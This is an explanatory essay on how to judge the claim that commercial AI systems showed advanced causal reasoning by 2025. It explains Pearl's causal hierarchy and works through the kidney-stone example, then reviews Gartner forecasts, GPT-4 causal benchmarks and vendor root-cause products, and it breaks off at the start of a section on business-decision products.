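# Have commercial AI systems shown advanced causal reasoning by 2025? How to check the claim

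## What causal reasoning is and how it differs from prediction

Causal reasoning means deriving new conclusions about cause and effect from assumptions, data or experiments. It differs from prediction, which needs only a dependable pattern. *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (Zhang, Ramezani and Naeim, 2021) gives the example of chocolate. Across countries, chocolate consumption and the number of Nobel laureates have a correlation of 0.79, so someone who knew only how much chocolate a country consumed could make a fair guess at its number of laureates. But wealth and good education probably increase both, so handing out chocolate would not win a country more prizes.

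Forecasters, analysts and software vendors have said that commercial AI systems would reason about cause and effect by about 2025. The claim can mean several things, some much harder to achieve than others. Much of the vocabulary for telling these meanings apart comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles.

### Three levels of causal question

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions into association, intervention and counterfactuals.

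An association is a pattern in observed data, which a doctor might use to judge how likely a disease is given a symptom. The notation P(Y | X) means how often Y occurs among cases that show X.

An intervention sets a variable from outside. "If I take an aspirin, will my headache go away?" is a question about an intervention. The notation P(Y | do(X)) means how often Y would occur if somebody set X for everyone.

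A counterfactual question concerns what would have happened in a given case had something been different. If someone takes an aspirin and their headache goes away, whether the aspirin was the cause depends on whether that headache would have gone away without it. Pearl's notation is P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was in fact y′. Interventional questions usually concern future events, as *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) points out, while counterfactual questions concern events that have already occurred.

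Pearl illustrates the difference between association and intervention with a shop that wants to know what will happen if it doubles a price. Its sales records may include periods of high prices, but the shop had reasons for raising prices then, perhaps strong demand or a competitor's closure. Customers may react differently to a doubling made without such reasons, so average sales from those periods are a poor guide to the decision.

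The levels also differ in how much a reasoner must know beforehand. According to *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), association needs only the joint probabilities of the variables, intervention needs a diagram whose arrows stand for real causes, and counterfactuals need the rules by which each variable gets its value. A model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer the other two kinds. The reverse does not hold in general, a result that *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) cites as the causal hierarchy theorem. A table in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places ordinary machine learning from a fixed set of examples at the level of association. It places multi-armed bandits, programs that learn by trying options and recording the rewards, at the level of intervention.

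### Graphs, structural models and the do-operator

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects. Zhang and colleagues draw one with three variables: a person's genotype, smoking and lung cancer. One arrow runs from genotype to smoking, since some genes make nicotine dependence more likely. A second runs from genotype to lung cancer, and a third from smoking to lung cancer. A missing arrow is also a claim, so leaving out an arrow from lung cancer to smoking means assuming that the disease does not make people smoke.

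A structural causal model adds a rule for how each variable arises from its causes and from chance. Formally it has four parts: background variables U, whose causes lie outside the model; the variables V that the model explains; a set of functions F, one for each variable in V; and a probability distribution P(u) over the background. In the smoking example genotype belongs to the background, and the two functions are

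smoking ← f_S(genotype)

lung cancer ← f_L(smoking, genotype).

The do-operator replaces one of these rules with a fixed value and leaves the others alone. Under do(smoking = yes), everyone smokes whatever their genes, so the arrow from genotype to smoking disappears from the graph, while the rule for lung cancer still applies. A barometer shows how far the result can be from ordinary conditional probability. P(rain | barometer low) is high. Pushing the needle down by hand does nothing to the sky, so P(rain | do(barometer low)) is just the ordinary frequency of rain. (Zhang and colleagues, who use this example, put it at zero, but that would mean that tampering with barometers prevents rain.)

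Once the rules are known, a counterfactual can be calculated by inferring the background conditions from what did happen, then changing a rule and working out the result again. In an unrealistically simple model, lung cancer occurs exactly when a person both smokes and carries a certain gene variant. A smoker with lung cancer must therefore carry the variant. If the rule for smoking is replaced with "does not smoke" and the variant is kept, the model shows that this person would not have had cancer.

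A confounder is a common cause of two variables that makes them move together without either causing the other. It is one of two patterns of arrows in a causal diagram that lead to most errors in practice. For example, smoking stains the fingernails and also causes lung cancer, so people with yellow nails get lung cancer more often, but cleaning their nails would not prevent it. Comparing smokers only with smokers, and non-smokers only with non-smokers, removes the false link.

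A collider is a common effect of two variables, and applying the same remedy to it creates bias. Rain and a sprinkler on a timer both wet the grass, and neither affects the other. But if the grass is wet and you learn that the sprinkler stayed off, it almost certainly rained. Looking only at wet mornings creates a link between rain and the sprinkler that does not exist across all mornings. Zhang and colleagues find the same structure in a survey that tested 3,000 people for COVID-19 antibodies at New York grocery and big-box stores. In their graph, risk-taking and past infection both made people more likely to be in the sample, so the estimate that 21.2% of New York City residents had caught the virus was probably too high.

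### A worked example with kidney stones

Medical records from London in the 1970s and 1980s supply the standard example of a confounder that reverses a conclusion. Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy*, compared ways of removing kidney stones. They counted a treatment as a success if, after three months, the stones had gone or had shrunk to less than 2 mm. Open surgery succeeded in 273 of 350 patients. Percutaneous nephrolithotomy, a keyhole operation through a small puncture, succeeded in 289 of 350. Keyhole surgery also cost about half as much, so the choice looks easy. The web essay *Confounding*, by the machine-learning researcher Léon Bottou, sets out the same patients by size of stone:

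| | Open surgery | Keyhole surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery did better than keyhole surgery for both small and large stones, but worse overall. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. It arose here because doctors tended to use open surgery for large stones, which are harder to clear by either method. Three quarters of the open-surgery patients had large stones, compared with fewer than a quarter of the keyhole patients. Stone size is a confounder because it affected both the choice of operation and the outcome.

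A hospital choosing a policy wants P(success | do(open surgery)), the success rate if every patient had open surgery, and the matching figure for keyhole surgery. Lu, Schölkopf and Hernández-Lobato (2018), in *Deconfounding Reinforcement Learning in Observational Settings*, describe two common ways to get such a number. One is a randomised trial. The other is the adjustment formula, which needs only existing records and a causal graph:

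P(success | do(treatment)) = Σ P(success | treatment, size) × P(size),

where the sum runs over the stone sizes. Two assumptions justify it. Choosing an operation does not change the size of the stone a patient arrives with, so P(size) stays as it was. And among patients with stones of the same size, nothing else influences both the choice of operation and the result, so the success rate in the records equals the rate that the hospital would get by assigning the operation itself.

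Of the 700 patients, 357 had small stones (51%) and 343 had large ones (49%). The calculation is then:

Open surgery: 0.931 × 0.51 + 0.730 × 0.49 = 0.833

Keyhole surgery: 0.867 × 0.51 + 0.688 × 0.49 = 0.779

So the estimate is about 83% for open surgery and 78% for keyhole surgery, almost exactly the reverse of the raw figures. The raw and adjusted figures average the same success rates for small and large stones, but with different weights. Each operation's raw figure reflects its own mix of patients, with small stones making up 25% of cases for open surgery and 77% for keyhole, while the adjustment formula gives both operations the same mix. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) concludes that a hospital that moved everyone to keyhole surgery because of its raw 83% success rate would get disappointing results.

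None of this follows from the table alone. Suppose the rows recorded heavy and light bleeding during the operation instead of large and small stones, with the same numbers in every cell. Bleeding is partly an effect of the operation, so adjusting for it would hide some of what the operation does. *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (2017) works through the kidney-stone data and warns that adjusting for the wrong variable gives a wrong estimate. The estimate therefore depends on the graph being right, which the records can't show. Pearl discusses a graph of this shape, in which one variable affects both the treatment and the outcome, and notes that its assumptions have no testable consequences in the data.

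Bottou suggests that this graph might be wrong because the availability of an experienced surgeon could have affected both the choice of operation and its outcome. Accounting for it might reverse the conclusion again. Random assignment would remove that worry, since nothing about the case, including the surgeon's experience, could then influence which operation a patient got. The difference could also be due to chance. After adjustment it is 5.4 percentage points, with a standard error of roughly 3.4 points, so the records are compatible with two operations that work equally well. The example also leaves out shock-wave lithotripsy, which breaks up the stones from outside the body and had a raw success rate of 92% (301 of 328 patients) in the same study.

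Suppose a patient with a large stone had keyhole surgery and it failed. We cannot infer this patient's chance of success with open surgery from its 73% success rate for large stones, because that rate also covers patients for whom keyhole surgery works. Among 100 patients with large stones, 69 might do well with either operation, 4 only with open surgery, and 27 with neither. Open surgery would then have rescued 4 of the 31 keyhole failures. Alternatively, 42 might do well with either, 31 only with open surgery, and 27 only with keyhole surgery, in which case open surgery would have rescued all 31. Both groups have success rates of 73% for open surgery and 69% for keyhole surgery. Even a perfect randomised trial could not distinguish them, because nobody can operate on the same patient both ways. Answering the question would require something close to a structural causal model of why keyhole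 operations fail.

### Knowing causes and working them out

A person can know that open surgery worked better in the kidney-stone data without being able to do any of the above. Causal knowledge means knowing particular facts about causes, such as that smoking causes cancer. Causal reasoning derives a causal conclusion that the reasoner did not already know. Chi, Li and colleagues (2025) make a similar division for language models in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Level-1 causal reasoning retrieves causal knowledge from the model's parameters or from the text in front of it. Level-2 reasoning deduces causal knowledge, including knowledge new to the model. They do not treat level 2 as always better, since retrieval is fast and works well for simple cases.

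The distinction matters for judging AI systems because the kidney-stone case appears in many textbooks and web pages. A system that names open surgery as the better treatment may be repeating what it has read. The same problem with invented treatments, new numbers and a different graph would be a better test. The two abilities are not fully separate, though, because the calculation above relied on the medical knowledge that doctors considered the size of the stone when they chose the operation.

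Causal reasoning covers two tasks. Causal discovery means working out the causal graph from data, experiments or background knowledge, and effect estimation means working out how much an intervention changes an outcome. The kidney-stone calculation assumed the graph and only estimated an effect. According to *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (2024), economists and social scientists mostly estimate effects, picking one treatment and one outcome in advance, whereas causal discovery tries to recover the relations within a whole system of variables.

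Traditional causal discovery methods look for links that vanish when a third variable is held fixed. If nail colour and lung cancer show no link among smokers or among non-smokers, a discovery program can leave out a direct arrow between them. But the same pattern would appear whether smoking causes both yellow nails and cancer, or yellow nails cause smoking and smoking causes cancer. The direction of the arrow between nail colour and smoking cannot be determined from this pattern alone, so somebody has to supply the knowledge that yellow nails do not make people smoke.

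Researchers label these tasks differently. *Causal Inference with Large Language Model* (Ma, 2024) reports that many researchers place causal discovery on a "Rung 0" beneath Pearl's three levels, as a foundation for them, while effect estimation spans intervention and counterfactuals. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses "causal reasoning" only for estimating effects from a given causal model. A developer who follows that usage could truthfully describe a product as capable of causal reasoning even if it had never found a cause. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (Jin, 2024) treats discovery and effect reasoning as separate formal skills and tests each with problems meant to be independent of empirical knowledge.

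### The systems at issue

The forecast could refer to several kinds of software. A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next piece of text from what came before. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to work through intermediate steps before it answers. An agent is a language model that can take actions over several turns, such as running code or carrying out experiments. Ma mentions two agents, Causal Agent and Causal-Copilot, which use a language model to call established causal-inference tools. A causal AI product is commercial software sold as a way to find causes or estimate the effects of decisions, and it doesn't have to contain a language model. Any of these might return 83% for open surgery, but they could reach it in different ways. A language model might have the figure from a textbook, a reasoning model might work out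 the weighted average in writing, and an agent might pass the patient records to a statistics package. A causal AI product might apply the adjustment formula to a graph that its user drew, in which case the user recognised stone size as a confounder.

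## Turning the forecast into a statement that can be judged

Most published forecasts about causal AI predict how widely companies will use the software and include little about how well it will reason. A forecast of reasoning ability needs different evidence from a forecast of adoption.

### Forecasts on record

The most detailed series comes from Gartner, a firm that advises companies on buying technology. Its yearly Hype Cycle charts place new technologies on a curve from early excitement through disappointment to routine use, with an estimate of how many years each will take to reach that last stage.

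In August 2022, Gartner included causal AI among 25 emerging technologies, with a horizon of two to 10 years for the whole group (Gartner, 2022). Its separate charts for AI were more specific. *What's New in Artificial Intelligence from the 2022 Gartner Hype Cycle* (Wiles, 2022) put causal AI five to 10 years from mainstream adoption. *Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence, 2023* (Jaffri, 2023) shortened that to two to five years, and the 2024 edition (Gartner, 2024) kept the same range.

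| Date of AI chart | Years to mainstream adoption | Dates this implies |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | 5 to 10 | mid-2027 to mid-2032 |
| July 2023 | 2 to 5 | mid-2025 to mid-2028 |
| June 2024 | 2 to 5 | mid-2026 to mid-2029 |

Mainstream adoption here means about 20% of the intended customers have adopted the technology or are adopting it. In both 2023 and 2024, Gartner put adoption of causal AI at 1% to 5% and rated it "Emerging", a label for expensive first-generation products that leading companies are trying out. Of the three estimates of when causal AI would reach mainstream adoption, only the one from 2023 included 2025, at the early end of its range. The earliest date in the 2024 estimate was mid-2026.

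Gartner published less about causal AI after that. Gartner (2025) announced that year's AI chart in a press release that discusses agents and data but not causal AI. TMCnet's *Gartner’s 2025 AI Hype Cycle Marks Shift from Flash to Function* lists causal AI among the technologies "gaining traction" but gives no number of years. Gartner (2026) summarised the next chart in an October article about governance, monitoring and cost, which also omits causal AI. These omissions don't show that Gartner had changed its estimate, since the press release and the article each cover only a few of the technologies on the chart.

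Even an accurate adoption forecast would not show whether the systems can reason. A fifth of companies might buy software that gives them wrong estimates, or few might buy a capable system. Gartner also defines causal AI broadly, to include causal graphs, simulation and other techniques that use cause-and-effect relationships to improve decisions. A program that applies the adjustment formula to a graph its user drew would therefore qualify.

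The Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA) is a Swiss foundation that surveys researchers about future breakthroughs. Its entry *AI foundations* forecasts "more robust AI that displays causal reasoning" within five years, and deeper causal and counterfactual reasoning within 10. The entry is undated, so it's unclear when the five years end. They would end by 2025 only if GESDA had written the entry in 2020 or earlier, which is unlikely because it discusses the weaknesses of large language models. The entry also gives no test for whether an AI "displays" causal reasoning.

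Sceptical forecasts have the same gaps. They predict which route will work but include no deadline and no result that would prove them wrong. In Gartner's 2023 chart, the analyst Pieter den Hamer wrote that more data or computing power was unlikely to fix chatbots' lack of reasoning. The causal AI entries from 2023 and 2024 recommend combining generative AI with causal methods for this reason. GESDA also holds that progress will require new designs, not just larger models.

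None of these forecasts mentions both causal reasoning and 2025, and none has usable resolution criteria (written rules for judging a forecast true or false). Anyone who wants to judge the claim has to write those rules, ideally before looking at the test results, because afterwards it is easy to pick rules that give the preferred answer.

### Vague and precise questions

Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, complains that people with confident opinions about AI tend to word them in ways that can't be refuted. Skeptics say that AIs can never reason, rather than that an AI will never beat a human at Go. Optimists do the same when they predict AIs "as smart as PhDs" instead of AIs that can pass a particular university's qualifying exam.

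A question on Metaculus, a website where people put probabilities on future events, shows the problem. It concerned Winograd schemas, pairs of sentences in which changing a word or two changes what a pronoun refers to. *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, gives the example of city councillors who refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated it. To see that the councillors feared violence and the demonstrators advocated it, a reader needs some idea of why officials refuse permits. The question, *2018 Winograd Schema AI challenge*, asked whether that year's contest would bring "significant progress". The 72 forecasters collectively put the chance at 33%, and the site recorded the outcome as "Ambiguous".

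Asking for a number doesn't guarantee that a forecast can be judged. Anthony (2018), in *What will be the best score in the 2019/2020 Winograd Schema AI*, asked for the best score in the next contest. Forecasters settled on 88.7, but that question ended as "Ambiguous" too, even though the ability itself had improved a great deal. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues report in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge (Abstract Reprint)* that several language models trained further on such sentences had passed 90% accuracy by 2019. Both Metaculus questions depended on a single contest. A question of that kind needs a rule for what happens if the contest is cancelled or nobody strong enters. A broader question would have accepted other tests of the same ability.

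A survey of forecasts for 2025 went better. The project AI Digest asked 421 people to predict the best AI scores on five tests by the end of the year, and Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the results:

| Test | Task | Best score at time of survey | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real faults in Python software | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
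| Cybench | Professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

Each question specifies a test with a fixed scoring rule. On RE-Bench, for instance, 0 is the score of the code the AI starts with and 1 is the score of the result human experts reached. Because the scoring is fixed, we can tell that the forecasts were nearly right for mathematics and 20 points too low for hacking. None of the five tests measures causal reasoning, so the survey is useful here only as a model of how to word a question.

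Even precise questions can be hard to settle. The RE-Bench result comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI notes that two other leading models might have scored higher, but nobody had run them. Epoch AI also raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its review. Another question in the survey was whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of how dangerously persuasive its models were. OpenAI stopped rating persuasion in April 2025, so that question has no answer.

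This kind of failure is fairly common. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that Metaculus has annulled about 8% of its questions. The paper also describes a system that writes forecasting questions automatically. An expert checked 100 of its questions by hand, and three had to be annulled because the data they named was not available. A forecast about causal reasoning would face the same risk if its outcome depended on one vendor's statement or one leaderboard.

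Making a question more precise can also narrow it until it no longer covers what people wanted to know. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code, so a high score does not mean AI can automate the research. Similarly, a score of 95% on a named causal benchmark is easy to check, but a model could reach it and still misread a hospital's records.

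### The forecast term by term

The claim to judge is that commercial AI systems had demonstrated advanced causal reasoning by 2025. Almost every term in it can be read loosely or strictly.

"Commercial" could mean any system that customers could use, or only products that a company sells for causal analysis. The broader meaning makes more sense, because a business with a causal question can put it to a general-purpose chatbot. A system that a company had announced but not released should not count. For example, OpenAI published test scores for o3 in December 2024, but the public could not use it until April 2025. Including o3 raises the best FrontierMath score at the time of the survey from 2% to 24%.

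Researchers also build agents by adding their own software to a commercial model, so a good result reflects both the model and the added software. The result supports the forecast if an ordinary customer could have built the same agent from tools available at the time. Otherwise, it shows only what the model might contribute to a future product. A system can also rely on people. Gartner's 2024 entry on causal AI suggests that generative AI could draft causal graphs from documents, but that humans would still have to check or complete them. If an expert corrects the graph before the software estimates an effect, the expert has done some of the causal reasoning.

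"Demonstrated" could refer to a vendor's announcement, a single impressive case or a result that others can repeat. Gartner's 2024 chart listed ten sample vendors for causal AI, and one of them, causaLens (2024), announced that Gartner had "recognized" it. Such a listing shows that a company sells something in the category, but not whether its causal conclusions are correct. A single success is also weak evidence, because a system that guesses between two operations will be right half the time. The pass mark must therefore specify the number of questions and the required score.

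"Advanced" has no fixed meaning. It could mean better than guessing, better than most people, or as good as a trained epidemiologist. Pearl's three levels, with counterfactuals at the top, don't supply a scale because they classify questions by type, not difficulty. The counterfactual about the smoker with the gene variant takes a few seconds to answer once the rules are known. Working out the effect of an intervention from messy hospital records is one level lower, but it could take a team of specialists months.

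The meaning of "causal reasoning" depends on whether recalled facts count and whether the system has to find the causal graph or only use one. Suppose a product on sale in 2024 correctly applied the adjustment formula to graphs that its customers drew. This product would have made the forecast true before 2025 began if estimating effects from a given graph is enough, but it would not count if the system has to work out for itself that stone size is a confounder.

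"By 2025" can mean by the start of the year or by its end. At the start of 2025, the leading models available to the public included OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At the end, they were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The difference is large, judging by the scores that Epoch AI reviewed, in which the best result on Cybench more than doubled over the year. The later date is more generous to the claim. If no system qualified by 31 December 2025, none had qualified by 1 January either, so a negative verdict covers both meanings. If a system did qualify by December, someone would have to test the older models separately to find out whether any had qualified by January.

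### Three readings

The vaguest terms are "advanced" and "causal reasoning". Three readings cover most of what a forecaster could have meant by them. The stronger the reading, the more of the work the system has to do itself.

| Reading | What the system must do | Example with kidney stones |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Answer causal questions well when it has all the information it needs | Given the results by stone size and the causal graph, calculate the success rate of each operation if every patient had it |
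| Middle | Reach correct causal conclusions from unfamiliar data | Given raw records for an invented disease, decide which variables to adjust for and estimate which treatment works better |
| Strong | Find unknown causes by choosing experiments, and do so reliably | Find out why some keyhole operations fail by deciding which trials to run |

On the weak reading, the question contains the assumptions, and the system has to draw the right conclusion from them rather than remember the answer. The question can belong to any of Pearl's levels.

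The middle reading also requires the system to choose which variables to adjust for. As the comparison of stone size with bleeding showed, the numbers alone are not enough to make that choice, so the system has to use what it knows about the world, or ask. Sometimes the correct conclusion is that the data cannot show which option is better. A system that always picks one would fail those cases even if its arithmetic were correct.

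On the strong reading, the system also decides what data to collect. It has to choose which variable to change, learn from the result and recognise when it has enough evidence. The cause need not be new to science. It could be a rule that researchers have built into a simulated machine, provided the system could not have known it beforehand. The word "reliably" matters because a system that changes enough variables will sometimes find the right one by luck.

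With these choices made, the forecast becomes a statement that evidence can support or refute: tests show that at least one AI system available to customers by 31 December 2025 could do what the weak (or middle, or strong) reading requires. The answer may differ between readings, so anyone who reports that the forecast came true should say which reading they mean.

### Which results count

Many of the relevant tests appeared after 2025. Their results still count as long as customers could already use the tested model in December 2025. Some of the tests used models that did not exist when the year ended, and successes by those models do not count.

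Counting later tests is reasonable because a model's abilities exist before anyone measures them. Two leading models, for example, had no RE-Bench score in 2025, but that did not make them less capable. A later test can even be better, because questions written after a model was finished cannot have been in its training data. But the researchers need to use the version that was available in 2025, since companies sometimes change a model without changing its name. They should also give it only the tools that customers could have used then.

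An ability that nobody had tested by the end of 2025 had arguably not been "demonstrated" by then. The simplest solution is to keep two records, one of what tests had shown by 31 December 2025 and one of what later tests showed about the same models.

A later model's failure is indirect evidence about earlier ones. New models are usually at least as capable as the ones they replace, so if a leading model from 2026 fails a test, its predecessor would probably have failed as well. Some invented numbers show how strong the inference can be. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a 2025 model could pass a certain test. If it could, its successor would pass with a probability of 90%, and if it could not, the successor would still pass with a probability of 40%. Then, if the successor fails, the chance that the 2025 model could have passed is

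(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.14.

If the successor passes, the same calculation gives a probability of 0.69. That is higher than 0.5 but far from a demonstration, because the successor may have gained the ability in the meantime. A later success is weaker evidence about 2025 if models improve quickly.

A later model's failure is weaker evidence about earlier models if the later model was small and cheap, or if its developers had improved its programming at the expense of other skills. It is also evidence only about the same kind of task. If a 2026 model fails to choose good experiments, that casts doubt on the strong reading for 2025, but it tells us little about whether earlier models could answer a written question that contained all the information they needed.

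## Listing the systems said to reason causally and what was claimed

Judging the forecast requires a list of the systems that people credited with causal reasoning and the evidence they gave. A claim qualifies if, by the end of 2025, somebody had said that a named system could find causes or work out their effects. This list is a selection, since theCUBE Research, the analyst firm behind *AI That Knows Why*, was tracking more than 20 vendors of causal AI platforms and tools.

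### The most cited claim, for GPT-4

The best-known claim for language models comes from *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023), by Emre Kıcıman, Robert Ness, Amit Sharma and Chenhao Tan. They tested models on cause-effect pairs, counterfactual scenarios and actual causation, and OpenAI's GPT-4 got the best results. Three of the four worked at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI.

The cause-effect pairs came from a public collection of 108 pairs of variables, such as altitude and temperature at weather stations. The task is to say which variable in each pair affects the other, and people already know the answers. GPT-4 scored 97%, 13 points above the best earlier method.

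The earlier methods, though, were given two columns of numbers without names. A common approach is to fit a curve that predicts temperature from altitude, fit another that predicts altitude from temperature, and prefer the direction in which the leftover errors look unrelated to the input. GPT-4 was given only the names. Anyone who knows that mountains are cold, and that cooling a valley does not lift it, can answer without any data. The 97% is therefore evidence of causal knowledge, and the 13-point margin is the gap between using that knowledge and trying to infer the direction from data.

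Some of OpenAI's older models could not do even this. In the results Ma collected, text-davinci-001 scored 50% on the pairs, no better than chance. Its successor, text-davinci-002, scored 79%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 81%.

Kıcıman and colleagues also tested models on larger systems of variables. On 100 true and false causal links about nerve pain, GPT-4 scored 78% with a basic prompt and 84% with a more encouraging one, according to Ma. On 48 causal relations about Arctic sea ice, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did about as well as, or better than, NOTEARS and DAG-GNN, two programs that search numerical data for a whole causal graph.

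The researchers tested counterfactual reasoning with about 275 short multiple-choice questions about everyday events. An example might be "What would have happened to the vase if nobody had dropped it?" GPT-4 scored 92%, 20 points above the previous best. These questions are counterfactual in Pearl's sense, but they mostly need common sense and no calculation.

Actual causation concerns which event in a particular story caused the outcome. GPT-4 had to decide whether an event was necessary (without it, the outcome would not have happened) or sufficient (it would have produced the outcome alone). If two people each start a fire big enough to destroy a house, each fire is sufficient and neither is necessary. GPT-4 scored 86% on these judgements. This task is closer to reasoning than the pairs are, because the answer depends on the details of the story.

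The paper is more cautious than many later references to it. It reports that GPT-4 had memorised part of the cause-effect collection, but argues that memory alone could not explain the results, because the models also did well on questions written after their training data ended. It also warns that the models fail in unpredictable ways. A user who cannot tell which 3% of the answers are wrong has to check all of them. The paper recommends using language models alongside existing causal methods, to supply some of the knowledge that would otherwise come from a human expert.

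Outsiders could repeat much of this work, because the main collections were public and anyone could pay to use GPT-4. In a separate evaluation, which Ma also tabulates, GPT-4 scored 91% on the same counterfactual collection. Changing the prompt also changed its scores in that evaluation. On COPA, a set of everyday cause-and-effect choices, it scored 90% with a basic prompt, 98% with encouraging language and 80% after seeing three worked examples. GPT-4 scored 76% on a different test of pairs, so the 97% does not apply to all such tests.

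### Claims by AI laboratories

Two Chinese companies explicitly claimed that models they released in late 2025 could reason causally. Baidu said ERNIE-4.5-VL-28B-A3B-Thinking, a small model that works with images and text, has "exceptional" causal reasoning in complex visual tasks. In the same sentence, Baidu praised the model's chart analysis and multi-step reasoning, without specifying which causal questions it can answer.

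Alibaba Cloud wrote that the "Thinking" version of Qwen3-VL, another model for images and text, can "analyze cause and effect" on complex science and mathematics questions. In support, it cited strong results on MathVision, MathVista and MMMU. The first two consist of mathematics problems with pictures, and MMMU has university-level questions from many subjects. A model can solve a geometry problem from a diagram without deciding what causes anything, so high scores on these tests are weak evidence for the causal claim. The developer Simon Willison noted at the release that the company had reported the benchmark results itself (Willison, in *Qwen3-VL*). Anyone could download and test either model.

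General claims about "reasoning" are much more common. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* refers to "advanced reasoning capabilities" and gives the example of a model thinking through safety rules before it answers a risky request. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes "a deeper reasoning model for harder problems". Neither statement is about cause and effect. Proving a theorem takes many steps of reasoning but doesn't require distinguishing P(Y | X) from P(Y | do(X)). A model that reasons well in general may also reason well about causes, but that needs testing, so such statements do not belong in a register of causal claims.

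### Products that find faults in computer systems

Many causal AI products diagnose failures in large computer systems. An online shop may consist of hundreds of small programs, called services, running on many machines. When one service fails, others that depend on it fail too, and engineers see many alarms at once. The root cause is the fault that started the failures.

The alarms can point to the wrong place. *Causal AI-based Root Cause Identification* (Jha, Rahane and colleagues, 2025) describes a database that ran out of its 70 permitted connections because a jammed program kept opening new ones without limit. Judging by its logs, the database seemed to need more connections, but enlarging it would not have fixed the fault.

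The paper, mostly by IBM staff, explains how the company's monitoring product Instana looks for such causes. In its main example, a front-end service A runs on machines 1 and 2, service B runs on machine 2, and service C runs on machine 1. Customers' requests take three routes:

- Request 1 goes from A on machine 1 to B.
- Request 2 goes from A on machine 1 to C.
- Request 3 goes from A on machine 2 to C.

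A request succeeds only if everything on its route works. Each fault therefore leaves a pattern:

| Faulty part | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service B | fails | works | works |
| Service C | works | fails | fails |
| Machine 2 | fails | works | fails |
| Service A | fails | fails | fails |
| Machine 1 | fails | fails | fails |

The program compares what it observes with these patterns and looks for the smallest set of faults that fits. If only request 1 fails, the fault is in B. If all three fail, the fault could be in A or machine 1, or less probably in B and C together. Engineers can then send a test signal to machine 1 and run a health check on A to tell these cases apart. A fuller version uses probabilities, because real requests fail intermittently and some parts break more often than others. For example, a service with newly changed code is more likely to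 be at fault than a rented machine.

Jha and colleagues present the method as an application of Pearl's work. In this example, however, the final step estimates how probable a fault is given a pattern of failures, much as a doctor judges a disease from its symptoms. The causal content is in the map of which parts depend on which. The software gets much of that map by tracking requests, and people supply the rest: the rule that one broken part makes a request fail, the simplification that each part either works or doesn't, and the decision about what counts as one part. That decision can change the answer. Engineers who can see only the shop's own software may correctly blame its payment gateway, while engineers who can see further will trace the fault to a balance-checking program behind it.

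Jha and colleagues report that Instana identified the root cause in approximately 90% of cases in internal experiments on large business applications. Outsiders cannot rerun these experiments, and independent tests of fault-finding have used other systems and failures. IBM announced the feature as "causal AI" in April 2024, ten months before the paper. IBM's *Introducing probable root cause* announced a public preview for customers that July.

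Dynatrace, a competitor, makes stronger claims. Its page *What is causal AI?* says the technique determines the "precise root cause" of a problem and is not prone to bias because it uses "actual data and not training data". But the kidney-stone records were also actual data, and they made the worse operation look better. Dynatrace's method is fault-tree analysis, which starts from a failure and traces its possible causes using AND and OR logic. An older Dynatrace page, *Meet Davis®, our radically different AI-engine*, says NASA uses the same methodology.

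Dynatrace's technical documentation makes a more modest claim. According to *Root cause analysis concepts*, the software combines known dependencies with the timing of abnormal events to arrive at the "most probable root cause". Suppose a verification service slows down, and a booking service that calls it slows down just afterward. The order suggests that verification caused the problem, but if the booking service has a long history of trouble, it may have its own fault. The software therefore also examines other monitoring data from the connected components.

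The program also relies on fixed time limits, treating two abnormal events as separate problems if they begin more than five minutes apart. Dynatrace's engineers built in this causal assumption, and it would fail for a fault that takes ten minutes to spread. According to the documentation, Dynatrace accepts some incomplete information and duplicate reports in exchange for fast alerts. Neither the documentation nor the marketing page states how often the diagnosis is right.

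Causely, a smaller company, sells a tool that starts from a library of known faults. The tool uses stored causal knowledge and a map of the customer's system to generate a signature for each root cause, which is the set of symptoms it should produce. It then uses a Bayesian network, a graph with probabilities attached, to infer which root cause best accounts for the symptoms. The analyst firm Intellyx's *Causely* (2025) likens the stored items to the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, which security programs use as a list of what to look for. New Relic's *Intelligent RCA accurately pinpoints root cause in seconds* announces a similar tool that places symptoms on a map of the system and ranks the possible paths between them.

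All four products start from a map of dependencies or a set of known faults. Based on their makers' descriptions, they are relevant to the weak reading of the forecast.

### Products for business decisions

Other products estimate what would happen if a company changed a price, a process or an advertising budget. No dependency map exists for these questions, so someone has to build a causal graph.

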